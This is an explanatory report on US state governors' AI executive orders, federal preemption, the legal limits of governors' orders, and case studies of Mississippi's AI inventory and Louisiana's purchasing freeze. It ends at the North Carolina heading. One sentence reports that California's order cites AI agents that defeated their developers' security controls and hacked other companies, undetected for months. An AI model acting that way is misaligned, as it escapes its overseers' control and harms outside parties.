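# State executive orders on AI in 2025 and the coordination of state AI rules without a federal law

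## Who makes AI rules in the United States

A state executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) is a governor's written command to state agencies about how they buy, use or study AI systems. Governors began issuing these orders in 2023. In 2025, governors of both parties issued more, while Congress passed no general AI law and the White House tried to limit the rules states were writing. The president also signs executive orders, which go to federal agencies, so this report uses "governor's order" for the state kind and "presidential order" for the federal kind.

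Both orders have narrower force than the word "order" suggests because neither is a law passed by a legislature. This limits a governor who wants to change what an AI company does rather than what a state agency does. The limit comes from how the US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states, and how each government divides its own power between lawmakers and executives.

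### Two levels of government

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states. The states keep the general power to govern, known as the police power. It covers laws that promote public health, safety and welfare, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes explain in *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer. A state legislature can therefore, without federal permission, set rules for a chatbot or for software that screens job applicants. Congress can regulate the same products because companies sell them across state lines. Where both have acted, a company must obey both sets of rules unless federal law displaces the state rules.

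### Statutes, regulations and orders

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can impose duties on private people and companies and set penalties for breaking them. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 sets baseline safety requirements for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the governor's press release, reproduced in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026).

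Legislatures often leave some details of a law to an agency. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes within the limits of the power a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and inviting public comment. In September 2026, for instance, Newsom signed a statute on certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks. The statute creates the certification and leaves the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria those bodies must meet. Lawmakers and agencies usually divide the work this way for a regulation, whether or not the agency puts these criteria through the full comment procedure.

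A governor's order applies within the executive branch. On September 22, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an order creating an AI Cabinet, a panel of outside experts who will advise the state on AI risks and incidents. The Illinois audit statute imposes annual obligations on AI developers, but the order imposes none on companies, and the cabinet can only make recommendations. Other governors' orders have more force within government. Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon signed an order a day later that set buying and safety standards for the frontier models that Oregon's executive branch uses (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies*). Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026), which Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the same month, creates a task force to respond to AI risks and sets new standards for data centers.

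California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on September 18, shows the limits of a governor's power to regulate AI companies. Newsom was interested in strong measures, including auditors stationed inside AI laboratories and a "kill switch" for frontier models. He did not order companies to adopt them, because such a requirement would have to come from the legislature. Instead, he told the Government Operations Agency to report by November 16 on whether amendments to state law could require them. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

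A presidential executive order is the federal counterpart of a governor's order. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature by one of its lawyers, describes it as a unilateral instruction to executive agencies and officials on how to carry out policy. Sehgal notes that a president can write anything into such an order, but it survives a court challenge only if it is a constitutional use of presidential authority. A later president can revoke it with a signature. On July 23, 2025, for example, President Donald Trump issued "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set standards for how federal agencies buy and use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

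### Preemption

Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law can displace state law. The doctrine comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. If Congress barred states from regulating some aspect of AI, and had the constitutional power to do so, courts would stop enforcing state statutes on that subject.

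Congress can preempt state law expressly, through a clause in a statute, or by implication. Adkins and colleagues describe the forms implied preemption takes. Federal regulation may be so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. A state law may also conflict directly with federal law, either because a company cannot comply with both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress can add a savings clause to protect certain state laws from preemption.

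In all these cases, courts look for Congress's purpose, which the Supreme Court calls the "ultimate touchstone". The Court has also presumed, though inconsistently, that federal law does not displace states' police powers unless Congress clearly intended it to. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have held that this presumption no longer applies when a statute has an express preemption clause. If Congress writes such a clause for AI, its exact wording will therefore matter a great deal.

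Only federal law can preempt state AI rules. According to Sehgal, a presidential order cannot directly preempt a state law, but a federal regulation can. The regulation must be authorized by a statute, and Sehgal doubts that the Federal Communications Commission, for example, could preempt state AI rules, because Congress gave it authority over telecommunications but no clear authority over AI development. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the December 2025 presidential order aimed at state AI laws does not by itself invalidate any of them.

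Even without a federal AI statute, a state AI law could be invalid if it conflicts with an older federal law written for another purpose. But a challenger would have to persuade a court of that conflict separately for each state law.

The dispute over whether preemption is desirable is separate and much older. According to Adkins and colleagues, supporters of preemption want uniform national rules and value the expertise concentrated in federal agencies. Opponents want states to have room to experiment and think state lawmakers answer more directly to voters. They also say state common law, the judge-made law under which injured people can sue, can fill gaps that federal regulators leave.

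### What federal AI law exists in December 2026

Congress has passed no broad law that imposes duties on companies because they develop or deploy AI, as the safety and audit requirements in California and Illinois do. Some narrower and more general federal laws do apply to AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI companies as it does to others. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 brief for Colorado's legislature, Lattof (2026) wrote that presidential orders mainly defined national AI policy and that no federal legislation regulating AI had passed, though the second claim is slightly too strong if taken literally.

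An executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, partly filled that gap for a time. *A Blueprint for the Future*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that Biden's order demanded more than any of the eight governors' orders issued since July of that year. The order gave federal agencies dozens of reports and other tasks, including guidance and standards for auditing AI systems and authenticating AI-generated content. An executive order can also reach private companies by drawing on an existing law, and Biden used a 1950 defense-production statute to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests.

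Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which did not require a vote in Congress. On January 23 he signed his first AI order of the new term, which called for a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. Lattof lists ten presidential orders from 2025 that deal wholly or partly with AI, on subjects such as schooling, data center permits and exports. The AI plan, published in July 2025, proposed using federal money to discourage state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome.

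Congress spent much of this period debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (JD Supra, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*). The White House released a draft national framework on March 20, 2026 (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026), and a bipartisan House proposal followed that June (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). By autumn, Congress had not passed a general AI statute.

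By then the pressure to act had grown. Newsom's September order cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned the electricity costs of AI, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called even that "relatively toothless".

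On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It is therefore neither a statute nor a regulation, and signing it does not displace state law. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

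The November elections may change this. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats were already debating how to set AI rules quickly, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, considers a federal standard possible but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of differing state rules that apply to the same AI product or company. That caution seems right, because a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

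### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2023 | Governors issue the first state AI orders, in eight states | FPF |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs a broad presidential order on AI | FPF |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden order and signs his own | Sehgal; Lattof |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | JD Supra |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs Senate Bill 53 on frontier AI safety | State of California |
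| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the presidential order aimed at state AI laws | Baker Botts |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House releases a draft national framework | National Law Review |
| June 2026 | House members propose preempting state AI laws for three years | Kelley |
| September 2026 | Governors of California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia sign new AI orders | State of California; Miller; Porter; Governor of Virginia |
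| September 29, 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord | Mascellino |
| December 2026 | Democrats prepare to take both chambers, with no general AI law in place | Smith |

The governors of California, Illinois and Oregon all cited federal inaction when they issued their orders in September 2026. Their complaint is partly partisan, since all three are Democrats criticizing a Republican White House, and Newsom's order blames "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders". But the federal gap is real, and it already existed when Republican governors in Oklahoma and Virginia signed AI orders in 2023. It is unclear how much of that gap a governor can fill alone, or what will happen if all fifty states try.

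## Where a governor's power to issue orders comes from and where it stops

State law determines how much a governor can do alone, and the answer varies by state. Williams and Sevor point out in *Governors' Emergency Powers in Light of COVID-19* (2024) that federal doctrine on the separation of powers does not bind the states, so a ruling on what a president may order does not determine what a governor may order. New Jersey's supreme court reads the state's constitution as creating a strong governor, while California's has described that state's constitution as favoring the legislature. Governors have generally gained power since the Revolution, when the new state constitutions gave them very little. Williams and Sevor cite the legal scholar Miriam Seifter, who concludes that most governors now have more power at home than modern presidents do.

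A governor's power comes from vetoes, budgets, appointments and the many tasks that legislatures have delegated. These powers do not by themselves let a governor make law by signing an order. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), Chief Judge Breitel of New York's highest court wrote that a governor has "only those powers delegated to him by the Constitution and the statutes". He found general agreement on that principle in the rulings he reviewed from other states. An executive order on AI therefore needs a basis in the constitution or a statute.

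### Three sources of power

The broadest source is the state constitution's grant of executive power. Pennsylvania's constitution gives the governor "supreme executive power" and a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. It does not mention executive orders, so the power to issue them is implicit, as Justice Todd wrote for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *Markham v. Wolf* (2018). The source varies by state. *Gubernatorial Executive Orders*, a Council of State Governments table based on a 2023 survey of governors' offices, lists the constitution as the source in South Dakota, statute in South Carolina and implication in Arizona. It lists several sources for many other states.

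This general grant mostly lets a governor manage the executive branch. According to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*, governors use orders to create advisory commissions, reorganize agencies and handle administrative matters such as hiring freezes. Some of these orders depend on the legislature not objecting. The Wyoming Legislature's *Limits on Executive Authority in Other States* (2024) notes that an Alaska governor who wants to reorganize the executive branch in a way that requires the force of law must submit the order to both chambers, which have up to 60 days of a regular session to consider it. Creating an AI task force would rarely require this kind of review, but creating an AI department might.

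A statute can also give a specific job to the governor or to an agency the governor directs. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi relied on such a statute in January 2025, when he ordered an inventory of the AI that state agencies use. His order, listed in the AGORA database of AI policies as *Mississippi EO 1584 (Foster Stakeholder Collaboration and Harness AI)* (2025), cites a law on making the best use of technology across agencies. When Mississippi's technology department issued its own AI policy that November, the *Acceptable Use Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it cited its statutory powers first and the governor's order second. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia cited both the state constitution and a section of the state code when he banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025.

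Such a citation can decide whether a court will enforce an order. Todd found it useful to sort orders into the three types a lower Pennsylvania court had used in 1975: ceremonial proclamations, directives to subordinate officials, and orders that implement the constitution or a statute. Pennsylvania courts will enforce only the third type. A governor may still issue directives to subordinates, but can't have a court enforce them and must rely on the subordinates' obedience and the power to replace them.

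Emergency laws give governors their widest powers. Every state lets its governor declare some kind of emergency, and in most states the declaration allows the governor to set aside rules. A few state constitutions mention emergency powers, but most of these powers come from statutes.

### No new law, and no new money

The order in *Rapp* applied only within state government. In October 1976, Governor Hugh Carey told a wide range of state employees to file detailed personal financial statements and to stay out of various political and business activities. Some of them sued, and they won in all three courts that heard the case. The New York legislature had already dealt with conflicts of interest in two statutes it passed together in 1954. One banned specified transactions, while the other set broad standards and left doubtful situations to case-by-case judgment. Carey said he was implementing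 those standards, but his order replaced the case-by-case judgment the legislature had chosen with blanket bans. Breitel called that a "nullification" of the statute.

The court had little doubt that the legislature could have imposed the same rules. But Breitel wrote that even the "impossibility of obtaining legislation" could not give a governor lawmaking power. So if Congress or a state legislature fails to act on AI, that may be a good political reason for an order, but it does not add to the governor's legal authority. Even Arizona, which reports reading its governor's power broadly, allows an order only where no statute conflicts with it.

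If a governor needs a statute to impose rules of this kind on tenured state employees, the case for imposing new rules on a software company without one is even weaker. Todd stated the general rule in *Markham*: "any executive order that, in essence, creates law, is unconstitutional".

Yet the Pennsylvania court upheld the order before it. Governor Tom Wolf's 2015 order set up a process for workers who give elderly and disabled people non-medical care at home to elect a representative. The representative would meet state officials at least monthly to discuss matters such as pay standards and training, and they would put any understanding they reached in writing. The Pennsylvania Homecare Association and others sued, arguing that Wolf had created a form of collective bargaining that the state's labor statutes did not give these workers. A lower court agreed, but the state Supreme Court reversed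 that decision five to two because the process was voluntary. The workers did not have to elect anyone, the officials did not have to agree to anything, and neither side could take the other to court over it. The justices sent back the question of whether releasing the workers' home addresses violated their privacy.

Chief Justice Saylor dissented in *Markham v. Wolf*, pointing out that a labor organization had used the governor's order to hold what it advertised as a "union election" and to seek deductions from workers' pay. His objection has some force, since a voluntary process run by the state can change how people behave. Under the majority's reasoning, a governor may invite AI developers to meet state officials or promise safety tests, but a developer that declines breaks no law.

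The state budget also limits what a governor can do by order. Governors propose budgets and legislatures approve them, so a governor can create an AI office by order but can pay its staff only from money the legislature has appropriated. Orders that reduce appropriations may also need consent; the Council of State Governments records one rule under which such an order takes effect only if the appropriations committees of both houses approve it. Emergencies loosen this limit too. Oregon's constitution lets the governor use general and lottery funds in a "catastrophic disaster", regardless of the purpose the legislature had set for them.

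### Which parts of state government must obey

A governor commands only part of state government. The legislature and the courts are separate branches, so a governor cannot tell judges which AI tools they may use for legal research. Even within the executive branch, voters elect many senior officials directly. Most states elect the secretary of state, the attorney general and the treasurer, according to the National Governors Association, and the governor appoints the attorney general in only five. Some states also elect the heads of departments such as agriculture or labor.

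Governors often have less control over education. Voters elect the head of the state education department in 14 states, and in another 20 a board or agency head appoints that person without needing the governor's approval. In most states, a board also appoints the head of higher education independently of the governor.

The 2025 AI orders are worded to stay within these limits. Reeves's order applies to Mississippi's agencies, departments, boards and commissions, "excluding Institutions of Higher Learning", the state's public universities. He took that definition from the state's technology statute, so the legislature had already made the exclusion. The order also requires agencies to cooperate with the inventory only as far as Mississippi law allows.

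Youngkin handled the same problem less strictly. The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) applies in full to executive offices, secretariats and executive branch agencies. Other units of state government must comply "in the manner which best suits their information technology capability and network security parameters", which is closer to a request than a command because each unit decides what compliance means. George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, chose to apply the ban fully, though this does not prove that Youngkin could have compelled it to. Two days after he signed the order, the university's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) announced that the ban covered all university-owned devices and university networks.

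The Virginia order also covers contractors who use state equipment and anyone who connects to a state wireless network. It therefore affects some private people, but only while they use the state's property, and they can still use DeepSeek on their own phones and connections.

A governor's power over state personnel also depends on their rank and job security. In *Rapp*, Breitel accepted that a governor may regulate the business activities of appointees who serve at the governor's pleasure. But Carey had no power to impose his restrictions on tenured civil servants or appointees with fixed terms, because a governor cannot simply dismiss them. His order also covered public authorities and other independent agencies that he did not supervise. The case concerned employees' private finances and outside activities, so it does not imply that a tenured caseworker may ignore a rule about which chatbot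 to use on a state computer.

A governor who can fire an agency's head may still be unable to exercise the agency's legal powers. In January 2011, Governor Rick Scott of Florida ordered the agencies under his direction to suspend rulemaking, the process of writing regulations, unless a new office on his staff let them proceed. He only asked agencies outside his direct control to do the same. Rosalie Whiley, a blind recipient of food stamps, asked the state's supreme court to decide whether he had the authority to issue the order.

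In *Whiley v. Scott*, the Florida Supreme Court ruled five to two against Governor Scott because the legislature had delegated rulemaking to the agencies and had specifically left agency heads to decide whether to propose a rule. Scott argued that he could direct these officials because he could remove them at will. The majority answered that "the power to remove is not analogous to the power to control". It said a governor could review the agencies' rules, as Governor Lawton Chiles had done in 1995, but could not give his own office a veto over whether rulemaking could begin, as Scott had. The two dissenters read the governor's "supreme executive power" more broadly.

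Florida's legislature soon rejected much of the majority's reasoning. The court had invited lawmakers to clarify the law, according to *The Direction and Supervision by Elected Officials of Florida Executive Branch* (2024). The Florida Senate's *2012 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2012) describes the bill, which declared that appointed agency heads who serve at the governor's pleasure have no power independent of the governor's direction. It passed the Senate by 29 votes to 11 and the House by 81 to 33. A Florida governor can therefore probably tell an appointed agency head whether to propose an AI regulation, but a court in another state might still follow *Whiley*. Either way, the agency needs a statute that authorizes the regulation. Florida law requires both a grant of rulemaking power and a specific law for the rule to carry out.

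### What an emergency changes

The clearest exception to the ban on making law by order comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an order that set rules for how counties would run that November's election, including how many polling places they would open, and identified the statutes it displaced. Two state legislators, James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, sued. The trial judge found that Newsom had issued more than 50 orders changing California statutes since the emergency began, and permanently barred him from using the state's Emergency Services Act to make or amend statutory law.

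The California Court of Appeal lifted that ban in *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021). By then the election was over and the legislature had passed its own rules for it, so the dispute about the election order was moot. On the wider question, the court held that the act lets the governor issue "quasi-legislative" orders, which work much like statutes, during an emergency. It also held that the legislature had not unconstitutionally given away its power by allowing them. The court relied on a section of the act that lets the governor exercise the state's police power in an emergency.

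Emergency orders of this kind can bind private businesses. According to a 2024 California Court of Appeal opinion, a trial judge relied on the 2021 ruling to uphold Newsom's pandemic restrictions in a later suit by the company Ghost Golf. North Dakota's supreme court also upheld the emergency law under which the state's governor had temporarily closed hair salons. Critics think California's courts have been too generous. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine?* calls the 2021 ruling the best illustration of how "moribund" the state's limits on delegating legislative power have become.

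Michigan's supreme court took a stricter view in 2020 and struck down a statute that let the governor issue "reasonable" orders that he or she considered "necessary to protect life and property". The court found that the words "reasonable" and "necessary" gave the governor no real standard to follow. It reasoned that the broader and longer-lasting an emergency power is, the more precise the legislature's instructions must be. It did not rule on whether Michigan's other main emergency statute was constitutional.

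Most states have yet to choose between these approaches. Williams and Sevor cite a 2019 survey in which 42 states explicitly let the governor change statutes or regulations during an emergency, but they count only eight states whose courts have resolved whether such powers are constitutional, including California, where an intermediate court ruled. Cases often end without an answer because the emergency is over before a court rules on the appeal.

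Schwab (2026) counts sixteen states in which emergency powers have shifted from governors toward legislatures. In April 2021, New York's lawmakers ended three of Governor Andrew Cuomo's pandemic orders, according to Albany Law School's *Exploring the Emergency Powers of the Governor in New York State*. Emergency powers vary enough among states that the same AI incident could give one governor broad powers and another very few.

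| State | Emergency rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The definition of a disaster includes a "cyber event"; the legislature can end an emergency or a single order suspending laws | Williams and Sevor; Albany Law School |
| Florida | The definition includes "technological" causes | Williams and Sevor |
| South Carolina | The governor may suspend regulations but not statutes; an emergency lasts more than 15 days only with the legislature's consent | Williams and Sevor |
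| Pennsylvania | An emergency lasts 21 days unless the legislature extends it | Williams and Sevor |
| Kentucky | An emergency lasts 30 days unless the legislature extends it; suspending a statute requires the attorney general's written approval | Williams and Sevor |

### Three sample directives

A governor's order is enough to make the agencies the governor supervises list every AI system they use, because asking subordinates for information is ordinary management. Some states make this power explicit. New York law lets the governor investigate any state department, board or commission and demand its papers. Florida's constitution goes further and lets the governor require written information from state, county and city executive officers about their duties. The Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 Mississippi AI Inventory* (2025) reports that 98 agencies, boards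 and commissions answered the survey Governor Reeves ordered.

Such a list will have gaps where the governor lacks authority. To include the courts, the legislature or, in many states, the universities, a governor needs their cooperation or a statute. Declaring an emergency might strengthen the governor's hand over executive agencies that normally act independently, but it would not give the governor authority over judges or legislators.

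A governor needs a statute to forbid private employers to screen job applicants with AI, because the ban would create a new duty for private companies. Strong evidence that the software treats some applicants unfairly would not change this. The governor could tell the agencies he or she directs not to screen their own applicants that way, as long as civil service law leaves them the choice. If a statute already lets a civil rights agency write rules on hiring, the governor could also press that agency to use its power. The resulting regulation would bind employers because the legislature had authorized it. A governor can also attach conditions to state contracts, but these affect only companies that want the state's business.

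An emergency declaration probably would not give a governor the power to impose the hiring ban. New York defines an emergency broadly, but the definition still requires widespread or severe damage, injury, or loss of life or property, or an urgent threat of one. Unfair screening can keep people from getting jobs, but it is the kind of ongoing problem that legislatures handle through employment law. In states such as Pennsylvania and Kentucky, the ban would also lapse within weeks unless lawmakers extended the emergency, and lawmakers willing to do that could pass a statute instead.

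Without an emergency, an order that makes AI developers publish their safety tests fails for the same reason as the hiring ban. California and Illinois set their safety and audit duties by statute, and governors have generally left such duties to legislatures. In April 2025, the National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence* counted AI orders in at least fourteen states and found that they typically dealt with state government's own use of AI and with topics such as workforce development and education. State bills addressed the duties of developers and deployers. Under the reasoning in *Markham*, a governor could still ask developers to publish their tests voluntarily.

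A governor may have more power over AI developers during an emergency. If an AI system were disabling hospitals across New York, the governor could treat the attack as a "cyber event". In a state whose emergency law is as broad as California's, a court might uphold an order requiring the developer to hand over test results that would help stop the attack. Michigan's governor would need to rely on a statute with more precise standards than the one the state's supreme court struck down. A permanent duty on every developer to publish its tests would be much harder to defend in any state, because the governor's extra powers end with the emergency. Judges developed most of these rules in disputes over pandemic closures and election procedures, so it is uncertain how they would apply them to an AI developer.

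## Orders that make state agencies inventory and control their AI

Most governors' AI orders tell state agencies to find out what AI they use and to set rules for it. In April 2025, the National Governors Association counted fourteen states with such orders: California, Oregon and Washington in the West; Wisconsin in the Midwest; Alabama, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Virginia in the South; and Maine, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic. The association had already counted at least a dozen in February 2024, in its *Briefing on Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

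Governor Josh Stein of North Carolina signed *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence That Benefits All North Carolinians* (2025) on September 2, 2025. Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana signed *State Government's Use of AI* (2025) two weeks later and amended it on September 29 with *Amended State Government's Use of AI* (2025). These orders brought the total to at least sixteen states by the end of 2025, and orders from Missouri and Illinois raised it to at least eighteen by September 2026. The true number may be higher because the association gave its own figure as a minimum.

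| State | Date in 2025 | Governor and party | Main command | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | January 8 | Tate Reeves, Republican | List all AI that agencies use or plan to use | AGORA |
| Virginia | February | Glenn Youngkin, Republican | Keep the chatbot DeepSeek off state devices and networks | Governor of Virginia |
| North Carolina | September 2 | Josh Stein, Democrat | Form oversight teams and propose AI projects for testing | North Carolina Office of the Governor |
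| Louisiana | September 16 | Jeff Landry, Republican | Buy no AI before December 15 and write policies by then | Louisiana Office of the Governor |
| Louisiana | September 29 | Jeff Landry, Republican | Get approval before using any AI | Louisiana Office of the Governor |

Virginia's order concerns a single product. The other three states tried to control AI in general, each with a different first step. Mississippi asked its agencies what AI they had, Louisiana barred its agencies from buying more AI for three months, and North Carolina told its agencies to find new uses for AI under supervision.

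### Mississippi's inventory

In August 2024 Mississippi set up a working group on AI, which studied eleven other states and then worked with Reeves's office on a draft, according to the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 Mississippi State Agency AI Inventory* (2025). The order Reeves signed the following January requires that department to list all AI that agencies are using, buying, building, testing or planning, review how agencies currently handle AI, and work with them on policy recommendations. Each agency must fill in a standard form and name a staff member to coordinate on AI. The order sets no deadline for these tasks.

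On April 15 the department sent agencies a spreadsheet to return by June 1, a deadline it set itself. An agency with no AI in use or under consideration had to send a letter from its head confirming this. Some agencies missed the deadline, so the department began following up in September and gave them until October 17. By then all 98 agencies, boards and commissions on its list had responded. That is a good result for an order with no stated penalty, though it took nine months and a second round of requests.

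In a summary dated November 4, the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services reported that 51 percent of the agencies used AI, that they had 232 AI projects in development or use, and that 84 percent of agencies had no AI policy. The full inventory lists 243 projects, including planned ones, at 44 of the 98 agencies, or 45 percent. The department does not explain the difference, so it is safest to say that about half of the agencies used AI.

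The inventory also describes the projects themselves:

| What agencies reported | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| In active use | 166 |
| Still in planning | 32 |
| For use only inside the agency | 207 |
| Low risk | 198 |
| High risk | 13 |
| Involving confidential data | About 45 |
| Fully automated decisions | 14 |
| No AI-specific policy or procedure | 187 |

These answers are most reliable on facts an agency can look up, such as which products it has bought. Microsoft supplied about 36 percent of the projects and OpenAI about 20 percent. About 90 percent of projects used proprietary products, and only 1.3 percent used AI custom-built for agencies. The department concluded that it could cover much of the state's AI with a few shared agreements and a common set of risk checks. That seems right, and the state probably could not have known it without asking agencies.

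The risk ratings deserve less trust because agencies supplied them, and most had no AI policy to guide them. The department acknowledges that agencies may have left out tools or put them in the wrong category. A coordinator filling in a spreadsheet will probably miss a colleague who pastes letters into a free chatbot, or a new AI feature that arrived in an update to old software. The project counts are also a poor guide to how much an agency relies on AI, because some agencies listed every configuration of a tool separately while others grouped them. The state's Arts Commission reported 19 projects and its Department of Transportation only 13.

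The 84 percent of agencies without an AI policy seem to include many that reported no AI, and for them the lack of a policy does little harm. A better measure of exposure is the 187 projects, about 77 percent, that ran or would run without AI-specific rules, although the state's general security and computer-use policies still applied to them. The department also says that 14 percent of projects involve confidential data, but that figure matches only the projects that use confidential data and no other kind. About 45 projects, nearly a fifth, use at least some confidential data.

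The inventory gives Mississippi a minimum count and a list of places to look more closely, starting with the 13 high-risk projects. The self-reported data cannot show whether a system works well or has harmed anyone, because the form did not cover either. Outsiders cannot easily check the individual answers, since Reeves's order protects the completed forms under the state's public records law.

It also gave the department an argument for going further. The November summary called for a statewide AI strategy with a governance framework, ethical guidelines and staff training, and the department issued its AI acceptable use policy the same month. Reeves's order had therefore produced a list and a statewide rule within eleven months. Only a later inventory or an audit could establish whether agencies follow the rule.

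### Louisiana's purchasing freeze

Landry's first order was much stricter. It barred state agencies from buying or licensing AI for 90 days, until December 15, 2025. By the same date, the state's chief information officer had to issue one policy on acquiring AI and another on managing the information that goes into it. The Office of Technology Services runs computing for most of Louisiana's executive branch, and the heads of agencies outside its authority had to issue both policies for their own agencies. The order also required an inventory of AI contracts and uses, but it set no deadline and did not require anyone to publish the inventory.

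In the meantime, agencies could keep using the AI they already had, but they could not give it personal information about members of the public, details of particular property, trade secrets, or confidential or legally restricted data. They also had to check any dataset for errors before using it in an AI system. In the order's preamble, Landry gave the reason as "Garbage In, Garbage Out", meaning that bad data produces bad results.

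The freeze expired on December 15 whether or not the policies were ready, but the data limits last until the policies are in place. If a policy were late, agencies could buy AI but would be unable to put much of their data into it.

On September 29, thirteen days after Landry signed the order, the state's technology office announced the first AI policy in *OTS Publishes First State AI Policy* (2025). The Baton Rouge television station WBRZ reported in *Office of Technology Services releases rules on AI for Louisiana state employees* (2025) that the office was the first agency to publish an AI policy after the order.

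The Louisiana Office of Technology Services' *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) lets employees use AI only through state-approved systems, accounts and equipment. They need prior authorization to enter confidential, proprietary or restricted state data into commercial AI systems. They may not let AI decide on its own about matters such as employment, welfare, program eligibility or law enforcement. A named person must review and approve AI-assisted work before anyone uses it, and that person is accountable for the decision. The chief information officer can grant only time-limited exceptions.

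This covers most of what Landry wanted on managing information. The policy has little on acquisition. Agencies must submit AI products to the technology office for review before buying them, but the policy sets no standards for approving them. If this does not count as the acquisition policy that the order demanded, the stricter limits on data arguably remain in force.

The policy also has a gap in its coverage because it exempts AI features that use machine learning "without a generative component", and lists spam filters, fraud filters and spelling correction as examples. Spelling correction doesn't need a human owner, but software that flags welfare applications as possible fraud can also work without generating text, and a wrong flag could delay someone's benefits. Another passage applies the policy to automated decision-making systems, so the technology office would have to decide which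 passage controls.

Bodies outside the technology office's authority needed their own policies. Louisiana's higher education board discussed an AI policy for its agency and a resolution urging the state's four university management boards to adopt similar policies by December 15, according to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal.

### Whether Louisiana banned Chinese AI

In a press statement, the Louisiana Office of the Governor described Landry's amended order as a ban, announcing that Louisiana's schools, colleges and state agencies could no longer use free AI tools created and operated by hostile foreign governments, including China's. The trade publication MeriTalk repeated the claim in *Louisiana Bans CCP-Linked AI, Sets Restrictions on Other AI*, as did the summary of the higher education meeting.

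The text of the September 29 order is weaker. Its preamble says the use of free software, especially from states such as China, "should be strictly prohibited", and that DeepSeek has "no place in our universities". But the numbered sections, which contain the order's commands, do not mention China, DeepSeek or foreign governments. The new command, in Section 2, requires the chief information officer to approve an agency's use of any AI source as secure and reliable. For agencies outside the technology office's authority, the agency head gives the approval.

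In practice, this may come close to a ban for most state agencies. A chief information officer who has read the preamble is unlikely to approve DeepSeek, and the acceptable use policy already limits employees to approved systems. But the policy lists no forbidden country or product, and an agency head outside the technology office's authority could approve a Chinese tool without breaking Section 2. The claim about schools is harder to support, because the order defines an agency as a state body and only directs local governments to cooperate.

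MeriTalk wrote that Landry signed the ban on October 13, two weeks after the date on the amended order. October 13 was probably the day he publicized the amended order, because the Pelican Institute, a Louisiana think tank, described only the original and amended versions in *Understanding the State Government's Use of AI Executive Order*. If he signed another order that day, the ban could have a firmer basis.

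The Pelican Institute shared Landry's concern about China but wanted Congress to set a federal framework because it thought state governments could not balance caution and innovation alone. The preamble to Landry's order cites a related appeal to Congress, in which 21 state attorneys general asked in March 2025 for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

### North Carolina's council, accelerator and oversight teams

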